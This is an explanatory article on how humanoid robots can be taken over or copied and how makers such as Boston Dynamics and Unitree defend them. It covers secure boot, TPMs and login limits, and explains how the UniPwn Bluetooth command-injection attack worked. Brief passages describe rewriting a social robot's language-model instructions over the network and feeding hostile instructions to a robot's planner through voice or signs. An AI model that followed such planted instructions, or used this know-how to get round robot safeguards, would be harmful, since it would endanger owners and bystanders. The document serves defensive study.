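# How makers of humanoid robots guard against takeover and theft of their AI

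## How a humanoid robot can be taken over or copied

A humanoid robot, or android, is a robot with a roughly human body, usually with two arms and a head that carries cameras and microphones. Companies build humanoids for factories, warehouses, hospitals, shops and private homes. Their bodies contain networked computers, often running Linux, that have the same weaknesses as other networked computers. IOActive (2026), a security firm that has tested robots since 2017, points out that a flaw in a robot, unlike one in a web application, which leaks data, can hurt the person standing next to it.

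The owner of a humanoid robot risks takeover, in which someone the owner has not authorised controls the robot's movement, sensors or software. The maker also risks having its software and AI models copied by a rival. A rival who extracts the firmware (the maker's software on the robot's computers) gets the results of years of engineering, and one who extracts the model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) gets the model itself.

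### The parts that matter

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) is one of the few detailed public descriptions of a humanoid robot's insides. Mayoral-Vilches took apart a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, for the robot security company Alias Robotics. Behind the chest cover he found a main circuit board with the processor, memory, a storage chip, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radio, and the electronics that drive the motors. The G1's joints can move in 43 separate ways, called degrees of freedom. A movement computer, which also keeps the robot upright, sends numbers such as a target angle to motor controllers, which turn them into electric current.

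On the G1, the movement computer also runs the camera and speaker. Root access to it (full control of its operating system) therefore amounts to control of the whole robot, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in a Russian security magazine. Many humanoid robots have a second computer, with a specialized chip, for running AI models. Both computers receive data from cameras, microphones, force sensors, and often LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

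Much of a humanoid robot's system lies outside its body. The owner has a phone app, and the maker has cloud services that hold accounts, relay messages and deliver updates. These services also receive telemetry, the data a robot sends about its own state and surroundings. Some makers also employ staff to control robots remotely, which is called teleoperation. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 separate software services inside the G1, including walking, arm control, voice, chat, Bluetooth set-up and updates, and any that accepts messages could offer an attacker a way in.

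### "Walk to the kitchen"

Following a single command through a robot shows where checks are needed. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), divides an AI-driven robot into seven components: perception, planning, policy, kinematics control, execution, the middleware that carries messages between them, and the outside infrastructure. Suppose the owner types "walk to the kitchen" into the app.

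1. The app has to establish that the person holding the phone is the account holder. Researchers have mostly studied the robot, its middleware and the cloud, and have paid little attention to this first step, although the app handles both login and commands, as *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) notes.

2. The command travels through the maker's cloud, or straight to the robot over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), the short-range radio link that many robots use for first set-up. The cloud needs two checks here: that the account is genuine, and that this account owns this robot. Until July 2026 Unitree's cloud skipped the second when an account asked for a robot's Bluetooth key.

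3. A program on the robot receives the message and has to check the sender again, because a stranger nearby can send one without going through the cloud at all. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) documents a social robot, Reachy Mini, whose conversation app had a settings page with no such check. Any device on the same local network could rewrite the instructions that steer the robot's language model.

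4. The perception component turns camera images and distance readings into a description of the room. Nobody can ask a beam of light for a password. Researchers have created phantom obstacles by firing timed infrared pulses into a LiDAR sensor, and the usual defence is to compare several sensors and reject readings that disagree.

5. The planning component, often a language model, combines the instruction with what the sensors report and splits the task into steps: turn left, go through the door, stop at the counter. In the notation of Gong and colleagues the plan is p = G(u, o), where u is the instruction and o the observations so far. An attacker can work on either input. A stranger's voice may reach the model as u, and a misleading sign on the wall may reach it as part of o.

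6. The policy component picks an action for each step, and kinematics control converts it into joint movements that the body can perform. These messages run over middleware, commonly a version of the Robot Operating System (ROS). Where the maker has left authentication off, any program that can reach that internal network can publish a movement command of its own. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined used a ROS 2 release whose support had ended in May 2023.

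7. The motors move. Little time remains for checking at this end, since walking and balancing loops often repeat in under 10 milliseconds. In one experiment, competing computations delayed the balance loop of a small research humanoid robot by microseconds at a time, and it fell over. Designers therefore do the expensive checks early in the path and rely near the motors on fixed limits of speed and force, or on a stop circuit that works without the rest of the software.

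Two other senders can enter the chain of control partway along. A remote operator can take the planner's place. The maker's update server can replace the programs that check commands, so a false update is worse than a false command.

Gong and colleagues classify each attack by where it enters the system, even if the harm appears elsewhere. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule to sort 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and found thin coverage of cloud services, middleware, long-term memory and trust between robots. The survey warns that the number of papers on a weakness is a poor guide to its importance. The flaws found in 2026 support this, since several of the most serious let attackers in through radios and cloud accounts, before any AI model was involved.

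*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviews 89 papers, chosen from 530, on the security of humanoid robots and sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers. The lowest layer is physical and includes the motors, power and circuit boards. Above it are sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, the applications that run tasks and receive updates, and the social interface of speech and gesture. An attack on a lower layer can affect the layers above it without another break-in. For example, someone who replaces the firmware can distort the robot's estimate of its own posture, which makes every decision based on that estimate wrong.

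The survey's defences include most of the measures that makers now advertise, such as verified start-up, signed updates, keys in a protected chip and authentication for internal messages. The evidence behind them is less specific to humanoids than the survey's title suggests. Many entries come from factory arms, drones and cars, with a sentence on why a humanoid robot ought to behave the same way. Mayoral-Vilches raised this objection within weeks or months of the survey, arguing that the field was classifying threats before it had taken apart enough robots to know which threats were real.

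### Two aims and several kinds of attacker

When makers guard against takeover, they treat everyone except the owner as a possible attacker. They have to suspect the owner too when they guard against copying, because a rival can buy a robot. This difference explains much of what makers do. A login on the phone app helps protect the owner, but it does not stop a competitor who opens up the robot. Encrypting the files on the robot's storage chip hinders that competitor, but it does not help an owner whose robot accepts Bluetooth commands from passers-by.

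The aims can even conflict, because the more tightly a maker locks the software, the harder it is for the owner or an outside tester to find out what the robot does and what data it sends back to the maker.

| Who | What they can reach | Usual aim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Bluetooth, microphones, cameras, the casing | Takeover | A check on the very first radio message |
| Someone on the same network | Settings pages, internal messages, video streams | Takeover, spying | A login on every service; encryption of traffic |
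| Holder of any account with the maker | Cloud services | Takeover at a distance | A check of who owns which robot |
| Thief or rival with a robot on a bench | Circuit board, storage chip, repair ports | Copying; a key that works on other robots | Encryption of stored files; keys unique to each robot |
| Employee or contractor | Source code, model weights, signing keys, teleoperation consoles | Either | Narrow permissions, logs, contracts and courts |
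| The maker itself | Updates, telemetry, teleoperation | Data or control beyond what the owner agreed to | Law, and settings that the owner can verify |

Surve and colleagues call humanoid robots "perimeter-less" because they work outside secured buildings, where anyone can walk up to them. A passer-by is therefore a more serious threat than in ordinary computer security. Even so, few known flaws require physical contact. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database that covers robots, drones and their AI software. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require physical contact with the hardware, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The records include only flaws that researchers chose to look for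 and disclose. Finding a network flaw costs little, whereas attacking a humanoid robot's hardware in a lab requires buying the robot, and a company that copies a rival's model has no reason to report it. The figure of 8 therefore probably understates the threat of theft through physical access by a wide margin.

Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet publicly documented a major attack on humanoid robots by criminals or spies, and Mayoral-Vilches repeated the remark. Researchers have since demonstrated working attacks. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, one of which starts over Bluetooth, and he reproduced the flaws on four robots. Such demonstrations prove that a takeover is possible but don't measure how often criminals or spies attempt one.

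### Checks, keys and signatures

Authentication checks that a sender is who it claims to be. People usually authenticate with a password, and machines by proving that they hold a secret key. Permissions determine what an authenticated sender may do, and they can be too broad even when authentication works, as they were in Shark's connected robot vacuums. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity to a server, but someone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The researcher who discovered the mistake confirmed it on two vacuums he had bought, and Shark's maker fixed it in the cloud in July 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

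Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between devices. Surve and colleagues cite an assessment which found that SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper lacked it, so anyone who could intercept the Wi-Fi traffic could watch and listen. Encryption at rest protects files on the storage chip from a thief who removes the chip and tries to read it on another machine. But a robot has to decrypt its own files to walk, so it needs access to the key, and most of the difficulty is in deciding where to store that key.

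A digital signature shows whether a file came from the maker and whether anyone has changed it since. The maker signs the file with a private key that stays inside the company. Each robot carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so every robot can safely hold the same one.

Secure boot checks software signatures at start-up. A small piece of code built permanently into the processor checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system and beyond. Nvidia's Jetson computers, which some robots use for AI, can work this way. Mayoral-Vilches found limited public documentation of secure boot for the Rockchip processor in the G1, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. Even when secure boot works, it only keeps altered software from starting. The genuine, signed software may still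 contain a flaw that an attacker can use once it is running.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores encryption keys and releases them only if the system has not been altered. During start-up, the robot records a fingerprint of each program it loads, and the TPM compares the result with the expected one. A thief therefore can't decrypt the files by removing the storage chip or replacing the software. Surve and colleagues describe an update system built on this principle that added only kilobytes of extra data. The protection weakens after a normal start, however, because the model weights then have to be in memory in usable form, where an intruder with root access may be able to copy them.

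### One key or ten thousand

Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots, and a skilled person with physical access to one needs a week to extract its secret key. If the whole line uses a shared key, that week's work exposes all 10,000 robots. Per-device keys, each unique to one robot, limit the exposure to that robot. To expose the whole line, the attacker would need to obtain all 10,000 robots and spend 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years.

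Extracting a key is equally difficult whether each robot has its own or all robots share one. Few people would spend a week extracting a key just to read the files of a robot they already own, but a week is little work for access to 10,000 robots. After a leak, the maker can cancel a per-device key on its servers, but it must replace a shared key in every robot, including those that stay switched off for months.

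Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree protected the configuration files on its G1 robot with two layers of encryption. One layer used the same key in every G1, and he recovered that key. The other depended on identifiers specific to each robot, and he could not fully break it.

Giving each robot its own key helps only if the system that issues the keys is secure. Unitree's Bluetooth keys were specific to each robot, but the cloud would give one to any logged-in account that requested it, so an attacker didn't need lab equipment or a week of work. Shark's vacuums also had unique certificates, but the permissions attached to them cancelled the benefit. Both makers avoided using a shared key, but their cloud systems recreated its main disadvantage. The private key used to sign updates needs similar care. It never has to be stored on a robot, but anyone who steals it from the maker's build system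 can sign false updates that every robot in the line will accept.

### Three grades of evidence

Most public information about the security of humanoid robots comes from the companies that sell them. A maker's statement is good evidence of what the maker intended, and is often the only source on internal design, but it cannot show that the engineers implemented the design correctly. The same limit applies to a maker's claim that it has fixed a flaw. When Laflamme's findings appeared, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described the corrected firmware versions as "unverified". Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that a release of 1 September should block the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it himself.

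A certificate from a paid auditor is stronger evidence, because someone outside the company has compared the product, or the company's procedures, with a written standard. However, the maker pays the auditor and normally chooses what the audit covers. A certificate for a cloud service, for example, does not cover the robot's Bluetooth radio. The public may also see the certificate without the findings. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that a certificate can go out of date as AI tools find new flaws in a product after the auditor has signed. The paper also reports favourable results for a defensive product, which call for some caution, but its argument about certificates does not depend on those results.

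The third grade is independent verification, a test or audit by a party the maker does not control, with a published method and result. In its first project, in 2017, IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank and UBTECH and found nearly 50 flaws. Such a test can show that a particular version had a particular flaw, but not that it had no others. If a robot has no published flaws, that may be because nobody has examined it. Testers also have their own interests. Mayoral-Vilches worked on his company's own robot and concluded that humanoid robots need the kind of AI security tool his company develops. He also withheld his method of initial access for safety reasons, which limits how far others can repeat the work.

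The scores in the survey by Surve and colleagues belong closer to the first grade than to the third, which they resemble. They scored three humanoid robots, giving Agility Robotics' Digit 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. For each attack, they multiplied likelihood by impact to get a severity, then estimated how much of the attack each defence would block and how fully the maker had installed it. An attack's combined coverage is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…, where each e is the share that one defence blocks. The final score is the average coverage over all relevant attacks, weighted by severity.

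Two defences that each block half of an attack thus count as 75% together. This is right only if they fail independently, and two defences that rely on the same key do not. The larger problem is that the scores were based on datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, not on tests of physical robots. The scores held steady when the researchers varied their estimates at random by up to 25% in 1,000 simulated runs, but random variation cannot correct for datasheets that consistently overstate a robot's security. The researchers advise against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities, since a simpler robot can score well merely because it lacks the parts that attackers would target. The exercise was more useful for showing where to look for weaknesses. It listed unauthorised access to programming interfaces among the G1 EDU's weak points, and Laflamme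 later found the same broad kind of mistake in Unitree's cloud.

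## Boston Dynamics: checks from power-on to login

Boston Dynamics is an American robot maker majority-owned by Hyundai Motor Group. It sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, and Stretch, which moves boxes in warehouses, and it is preparing a humanoid robot, Atlas, for its first customers. In 2024 Boston Dynamics published a white paper on Spot's security that describes which program checks which at start-up, which network ports stay open, and which attacks the company does not expect to stop. No maker appears to have published an equally detailed account for a humanoid robot, so Spot is the best available example of how secure boot, a TPM, signed updates and logins work together in one product.

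The white paper covers Spot's version 4.0 software and the Site Hub, a server that customers install on their own premises to run Orbit, Boston Dynamics' software for managing fleets of robots. The company designed both products to withstand attackers who can reach them only over a network, including through a compromised device mounted on the robot. It also aims to stop most attackers who can touch the robot, especially those who have only a few moments or can reach only the outside. It does not promise to stop someone who carries a robot away.

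### From power-on to a running robot

Spot starts up much as a PC does, using a standard called UEFI Secure Boot. The first code to run is the platform firmware, which comes from Intel and the maker of the circuit board. This firmware looks for the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and for the kernel, the operating system's core. Neither runs unless it has a valid signature made with Boston Dynamics' Secure Boot key.

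The kernel then has to unlock an encrypted part of the storage, which holds the rest of the robot's programs. During manufacture, the TPM encrypts, or "seals", the key file for this storage and ties it to measurements of the robot in its factory condition. At every later start, the robot repeats the measurements, and the TPM releases the key file only if they match. The measurements cover the platform firmware, small programs built into add-on hardware, the start-up drivers and settings, and the Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signatures the robot accepts.

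Software can change a TPM register only by extending it, which replaces the current value R_old with R_new = H(R_old ‖ m), so a program cannot write in the expected measurement directly. In this rule, m is the fingerprint of the component about to run, ‖ means "followed by", and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit changes. Each value therefore depends on everything measured before it, so later code cannot remove the trace left by a tampered component that loaded earlier.

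Once the storage is open, every program the kernel runs comes from a read-only volume. Spot protects this volume with a signed hash tree, and the kernel checks data against the tree each time it reads from the volume. This avoids the delay of checking one signature over the entire volume at start-up, and it also detects changes made after start-up, which a single check would miss.

Boston Dynamics does not give the volume's size, but an example shows why a tree is fast. Suppose the volume holds 4 gigabytes in 1,048,576 blocks of 4,096 bytes, and each fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 fingerprints. The fingerprints of all the data fill 8,192 blocks, the fingerprints of those blocks fill 64, and the fingerprints of those 64 fit into one block at the top. The company needs to sign only the fingerprint of that top block. To check a block of data, the kernel follows three levels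 of fingerprints upwards without reading the other million data blocks. If a check fails, Spot stops operating.

Each Boston Dynamics robot generates its own storage keys in the factory. The company keeps no copy, so it could not decrypt a customer's storage chip even if ordered to.

Secure boot does not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the genuine software once it is running. Boston Dynamics points out that a restart removes a temporary change made this way, but the flaw remains, and the attacker can exploit it again until an update fixes it. The company also builds its programs with standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit, such as loading the programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

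### Updates and signing keys

Each Spot update is a single file that contains all of the robot's software. The robot checks that Boston Dynamics signed the whole file, backs up the customer's settings, and returns to the previous version if something interrupts the installation. The customer's administrator chooses when to install it. In 2024 the company argued that customers need not worry about "over the air" updates, since Spot's updates used no network infrastructure. Orbit 5.0 later introduced over-the-air updates for Spot, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The signature should protect a file however it arrives, but the white paper predates over-the-air updates and does not describe them.

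The company also encrypts the update file to make it harder to study. The robots probably share one decryption key, since they all receive the same file and must be able to open it. Someone who extracted that key from one Spot could read the software for the whole line, which would help a rival copy it, but they could not use the key to sign a false update. Boston Dynamics does not explain whether Spot refuses an older update with a known flaw, which would still carry a genuine signature.

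Boston Dynamics keeps its Secure Boot keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that makes signatures on request without revealing the key. Suppliers never receive these keys, even during manufacture. The HSM protects the keys from theft, but it cannot check whether the files it signs are safe. An intruder in the company's build system, or an employee with permission to request signatures, might get it to sign a malicious kernel. Protection against this depends on the company's internal procedures, which the white paper only outlines.

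### Accounts, tokens and service staff

Driving Spot or seeing through its cameras should require an account, and the customer controls the accounts. Administrators can configure the robot, while ordinary users can only operate it, for example by driving it or sending it to a location. Passwords must have at least 12 characters and cannot be all digits, commonly used, or very similar to the username.

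Spot allows six login attempts per account every 60 seconds, or 8,640 a day. At that rate, someone with a list of a million likely passwords would need about 116 days to try them all on one account. The limit matters mostly for easily guessed passwords. A random string of 12 lower-case letters has 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, possible values, and trying them all at the same rate would take some 30 billion years.

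Spot limits each account to six login attempts a minute, so an attacker can't get more guesses at an account by switching computers. The attacker can get more guesses overall by trying one password on many accounts, up to 120 a minute on a robot with 20 accounts. If Spot counts every attempt, as the white paper's wording suggests, a stranger on the network could also lock out the rightful user by repeatedly using up the account's six attempts.

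The Site Hub login, which leads to a fleet, has a much looser limit than the login for one robot. It allows five attempts per second from each network address. One computer could make 432,000 guesses a day and finish the same list of a million in a little over two days, and an attacker with several addresses would finish sooner. Orbit measures the strength of new passwords, which should keep the most obvious ones off the server.

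After a successful login, Spot issues an access token, a signed pass that the user's program presents with each request in place of the password. Each robot signs tokens with its own key, and other robots reject them. This rules out the kind of mistake found in Shark's vacuums, where someone with one machine's certificate could control others.

Every connection to Spot's web pages and programming interface uses TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites. TLS protects a password only if the program that sends it checks that it has reached the real robot. Boston Dynamics states that its own programs do this correctly, but customers who write their own must handle the check themselves. Customers can also register an outside service, such as a program on another computer, and reach it through Spot. Spot usually forwards that traffic without encryption, and it may cross a wireless network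 or the public internet.

Boston Dynamics lists 12 web addresses on Spot that work without a login. Most of them are used for logging in, so they can't require a login themselves. Others let anyone on the network ask for the robot's identity or create an encrypted fault log.

Boston Dynamics also keeps access to its robots for its own technicians, and promises to use it only for support, with notice and the customer's consent. A technician needs a short-lived certificate specific to one robot. The company's HSM controls who can get a certificate and records the employee and the robot. Customers cannot inspect those records, but they can block the technicians' port on their own network without disrupting Spot's normal operation. Blocking the port is the most useful of these measures for a customer who doubts the company's promises, because it requires no trust in Boston Dynamics.

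The fault logs that customers send to Boston Dynamics for repair work can contain images and sound from the robot's surroundings. According to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, only Boston Dynamics can decrypt these logs, because they also contain details of Spot's internal systems. Customers decide whether to send a log and can leave out images, but they cannot read the file before sending it.

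### Who may drive

To start Spot's motors after logging in, a program must synchronise its clock with the robot, acquire a "lease", maintain a software stop and switch on motor power, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a page for software developers.

A lease is a temporary claim to control the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, only one program at a time can hold the lease for a given part of the robot, which may be the whole body or just the arm, gripper or legs. The holder keeps sending signals to show that it is still active. If the signals stop for too long, the lease becomes "stale" and another program can acquire it.

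Leases carry numbers so that Spot can recognise old commands. For example, a tablet may hold lease 5 when an inspection program takes over with lease 6. The program can delegate to Spot's navigation software by adding a second number, which gives [6, 1]. If the tablet then sends a command marked [5, 13], Spot rejects it, because 6 is higher than 5 and the second number counts only when the first numbers are equal. This prevents the tablet from accidentally steering a robot that has started another job.

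The lease is meant to prevent accidental commands rather than to keep out attackers, and another program can take it by force. In its documentation, Boston Dynamics asks developers to leave this to people who know what they are taking over. Programs can also read Spot's camera images without holding a lease. The lease would therefore probably not stop someone with a stolen password, so keeping strangers out depends on the login.

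### Three attacks against the checks

**Removing the disk.** A thief who removes Spot's disk and connects it to a laptop finds encrypted data. The key file is on the disk too, but only the original robot's TPM can open it, so moving the disk into another Spot also fails. If the thief instead keeps the robot whole and starts it normally, the TPM releases the key, as designed, but the running robot asks for a password.

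If an attacker replaces the kernel, the platform firmware should reject the new one because Boston Dynamics has not signed it. The attacker might then try to switch off Secure Boot in the firmware settings, but a long password, different for each robot, protects those settings. An attacker who got past the password could start the unsigned kernel, but switching off Secure Boot would change one of the TPM's measurements. The TPM would then not release the key needed to open Spot's programs and data. If an attacker alters another program without changing the kernel, the hash tree should reveal the change.

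**Attaching a hostile payload.** In robotics, a payload is equipment that a customer mounts on the robot, such as a camera or an extra computer. A payload plugged into Spot joins an internal network, where a firewall limits what it can reach on the robot. The device can send a registration request without logging in, but a logged-in person must approve it on the administration page before Spot recognises the device. The device then receives a renewable token that lasts 12 hours.

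The defence against a hostile payload is the weakest of the three because it depends partly on whoever approves payloads and partly on the other payloads installed. Spot has no firewall between payloads, so an unapproved malicious device could attack an approved one. If the approved device stores its password insecurely, the attacker could then log in as that device. Boston Dynamics says that its own payloads store credentials securely, and it encourages other makers to do the same and to give each device a unique random password. It does not describe any check that makers follow this advice.

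### Theft and unlimited time

Boston Dynamics writes that Spot "on its own cannot prevent a human from stealing the robot", and gives the terms of use as the reason. This probably refers to rules like those in its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the contract for rented robots, which forbids customers to use Spot to harm or intimidate anyone. Such a ban would leave the robot few ways to resist a thief. The company also accepts that someone with a stolen Spot and unlimited time might find new ways to reach the robot's data, and it advises customers to plan their own physical security.

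Per-device keys limit the damage from such a theft, but only for stored data. Spots on the same software release run the same programs, so a thief who finds a flaw in one robot's network software may be able to use it against others without physical access to them.

A rival company can buy a Spot openly and study it for as long as it likes. The robot decrypts its own storage at every normal start, so protection against copying depends on the running software having no flaw that gives root access. The white paper focuses on customers' data and doesn't mention AI models or their weights. Many of the measures it describes would also hinder someone trying to copy a model, but Boston Dynamics doesn't say how well.

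### Stretch

*Stretch Security*, a one-page company sheet from 2025, describes a similar design for the Stretch robot. Stretch encrypts its data with a key that the TPM does not release if Secure Boot fails. It accepts only signed and encrypted updates, and the owner decides when to install them. Accounts are for either administrators or restricted operators, and each robot ships with its own random passwords.

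Stretch is harder to judge than Spot because its sheet is only a one-page summary. The sheet mentions a limit on login attempts but gives no number, so readers cannot repeat the 116-day calculation for Stretch. It also states that every web address and programming interface requires a login, whereas the Spot paper lists 12 exceptions. Stretch may be stricter, or the sheet may omit exceptions for lack of space. Critics can find more weaknesses when a maker publishes more detail, so a short list of weaknesses does not necessarily mean that a robot is more secure.

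The sheet lists a "discrete" TPM for Stretch, a chip separate from the processor, so the disk key has to travel between the two when the TPM releases it. Someone with physical access to the robot might try to intercept the key on the way and use it to decrypt a removed disk. Designers can encrypt that connection, but Boston Dynamics does not say whether it has.

The sheet also lists the operator's tablet, which runs Android 12. Google released that version in 2021, and the company says the tablet's manufacturer provides updates. An attacker who controls a tablet with a valid login can command the robot without defeating Secure Boot or the TPM, so the tablet's security matters as much as the robot's.

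### What outsiders have checked

In the white paper, Boston Dynamics describes only in-house testing. Its engineers review a product's design and code, run tools that search the code for mistakes, attack running software with automated tests, and check each release against its security requirements. This process is sensible and more than many makers describe, but the company publishes no results.

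Boston Dynamics says in its Stretch sheet that "contracted security consultants" assess its products, and MFE IS, a reseller, advertises that third-party experts have audited Spot. Neither source names an auditor or gives any findings, so a customer cannot tell how long the reviews took or whether they covered the start-up chain. In the same sheet, Boston Dynamics says it aligns its internal IT with the CIS Controls, a public checklist. This is a weaker claim than certification to a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, which requires approval from an outside auditor.

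Academic work has not supplied the missing independent tests. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications, puts makers' documents in the lowest of three grades of evidence because they lack independent validation. Yet its table of defences marks encryption, authentication and signed firmware as validated on four-legged robots, based only on Spot and the company's own description. A reader who saw only the table could easily mistake a maker's claim for a laboratory result. Sabouri also credits Spot with requiring digital certificates from the programs that connect to it, a feature the white paper does not mention. None of the few experimental studies that the survey names as directly relevant is a security test of Spot.

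There also appears to be no CVE number (the public catalogue number of a disclosed software flaw) for any Boston Dynamics robot, and no published independent security test of one. The robots may be unusually secure, but it may also be that few people have looked for flaws, or that those who found some reported them privately.

Boston Dynamics' rules discourage outside testing and publication. The company invites researchers to report flaws but does not pay them, according to *Vulnerability Reporting*, the terms of its disclosure programme. Researchers may disrupt or compromise only robots they own, and only as their agreements with the company allow. They must also keep the details of a report from third parties until Boston Dynamics confirms that it has completely fixed the problem. The terms set no deadline, so a researcher could have to stay silent for years.

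The contract for rented Spots also forbids customers to disassemble or reverse engineer the robot, or to let anyone else try. The contract normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer who breaks this rule loses that protection. A researcher who rented a Spot and took it apart, as Mayoral-Vilches did with a Unitree G1, would therefore risk such a claim. The ban is understandable, because a rival could use the same teardown to copy the robot. But the contract makes no exception for security research, so it also bars people who could tell customers whether the protection against takeover works.

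The white paper is still more useful as evidence than an advertisement. Its claims are specific enough for a tester to disprove, and the company discloses weaknesses such as the unencrypted traffic and the lack of a firewall between payloads. This suggests that the engineers described the product as they understood it. Whether Spot behaves that way under attack remains unverified.

### Atlas

Boston Dynamics (2026) announced the product version of Atlas, a humanoid robot that can lift up to 50 kg, on 5 January. The robot can work autonomously, and people can also steer it with a tablet or control it by teleoperation. The company planned to send the first fleets to a Hyundai site and to Google DeepMind, whose AI models it intends to use in the robot. The announcement covers safety features such as detecting people nearby, but it contains nothing about secure boot, encryption or logins.

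In July 2026 Boston Dynamics still described the white paper on its website as covering Spot and the Site Hub, and no equivalent for Atlas appears to be public. The company says its Product Security team includes engineers on all projects, so Atlas has probably received some of the same attention. But Atlas may not have the same protections, because Spot's start-up chain depends on particular hardware, including a TPM and firmware from Intel, and the company has not said which of these parts Atlas shares.

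Orbit is one publicly known connection between Spot and Atlas. It links Atlas to warehouse and factory systems, so its login will matter for Atlas too. If Orbit still allowed five login attempts a second when customers connected a fleet of humanoid robots, an attacker could guess passwords for that fleet 50 times as fast as for a single Spot account. Boston Dynamics may have changed the limit since 2024, and the cloud version of Orbit may have a different one.

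Atlas will also raise the problem of securing learned tasks, which Spot's design mostly leaves aside. Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas has learned a task, the company can copy it immediately to the whole fleet. That makes a learned task as powerful as a software update, and a false one would spread just as quickly. Spot's signed hash tree protects programs that change only when the company issues a release, but customers will want to teach Atlas new tasks much more often than that.

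Aya Durbin, the product director for Atlas, described this aim in a podcast interview, the Association for Advancing Automation's *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026). She wants customers to be able to train the robot easily, and none of its first applications will be hard-coded. Such freedom is already difficult to combine with signatures on the Site Hub, a server on which customers can install their own programs, called Extensions. The server encrypts Extensions, but the company's signature check does not cover them, and Boston Dynamics advises administrators to judge for themselves whether to trust them. If the company treated learned tasks on Atlas the same way, the customer's administrator would be the main check on what a robot that can lift 50 kg had learned to do.

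Atlas will also take commands from customers' computers. Durbin said a factory's system will be able to tell the robot which part to pick up and where to put it. Someone who broke into that system could send orders through a legitimate connection, and checking the login would not detect the intrusion. She said customers must do IT and security work before a robot arrives, but she did not describe how Atlas checks such orders. The company plans its first customer pilots for 2028, and Hyundai has committed to building 30,000 Atlas robots a year from 2030.

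## Unitree: two Bluetooth takeovers and the repairs

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, China, became known for its four-legged robots and now also sells humanoids. Outsiders have published far more flaws in its products than in those of Boston Dynamics, partly because Unitree's robots are comparatively affordable. A G1 costs about $20,000, and Mayoral-Vilches explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because they can obtain and afford its robots. Their work makes Unitree the best-documented case of a humanoid robot maker responding to outside tests. Researchers took over its robots through the same feature, Wi-Fi set-up over Bluetooth, in 2025 and again in 2026.

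### A radio link that works before any login

A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi name and password before it can join the network. Few robots have a keyboard, so the owner usually types these into a phone app, which sends them over BLE. The robot has to accept this message from a phone it has never connected to before, possibly without an internet connection to verify the sender.

Makers of household devices often require the owner to press a button on the device or scan a code printed on it, which makes it harder for a passer-by to take control. They can also close the set-up channel once the device is online. Unitree relied mainly on encrypting the set-up messages, and its robots kept listening for them after set-up.

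### UniPwn

*Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025), published on 20 September 2025, showed how anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access to four Unitree models: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Makris and Finisterre called the attack UniPwn. A third researcher, Konstantin Severov, had built the first working version in April. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid robot. All four models were vulnerable because they share firmware, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws.

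The robots accepted only encrypted set-up messages, but they all used the same key. Makris extracted the key and published it on X in July 2025, so anyone who saw his post could get past the encryption. Unitree could fix this only by replacing the key in every robot.

The login added almost no protection. The robot decrypted the sender's message and treated the sender as an authorised user if it contained a fixed word, which, like the key, was the same in every robot. Anyone who had the key could encrypt that word, so the login showed only that the sender knew how Unitree robots worked, not that they were allowed to control that particular robot.

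The most damaging mistake came after the login, when the robot inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a line of text and ran it as an operating system command with root privileges. Punctuation in such a line separates the instructions from the data, so if the user's text contains the same punctuation, the system can treat the rest of that text as a new instruction. Programmers call this command injection, and they normally prevent it by passing the data separately from the command or by neutralising the special characters first. Unitree's code did neither, so a stranger could enter a command in place of the network's name.

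A secure login would have kept strangers from exploiting this mistake, but authorised users could still have turned permission to change the Wi-Fi into full control of the operating system, as AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) notes. AHA!, or Austin Hackers Anonymous, is a hacker group that issues CVE numbers.

UniPwn has four CVE numbers. CVE-2025-60250 covers the shared key and CVE-2025-60251 the fixed word. The command injection has two, CVE-2025-35027 and CVE-2025-60017, because Unitree made the same mistake in two scripts, one for joining a Wi-Fi network and one for creating the robot's own. AHA! pointed out that engineers could repair one script and leave the other vulnerable.

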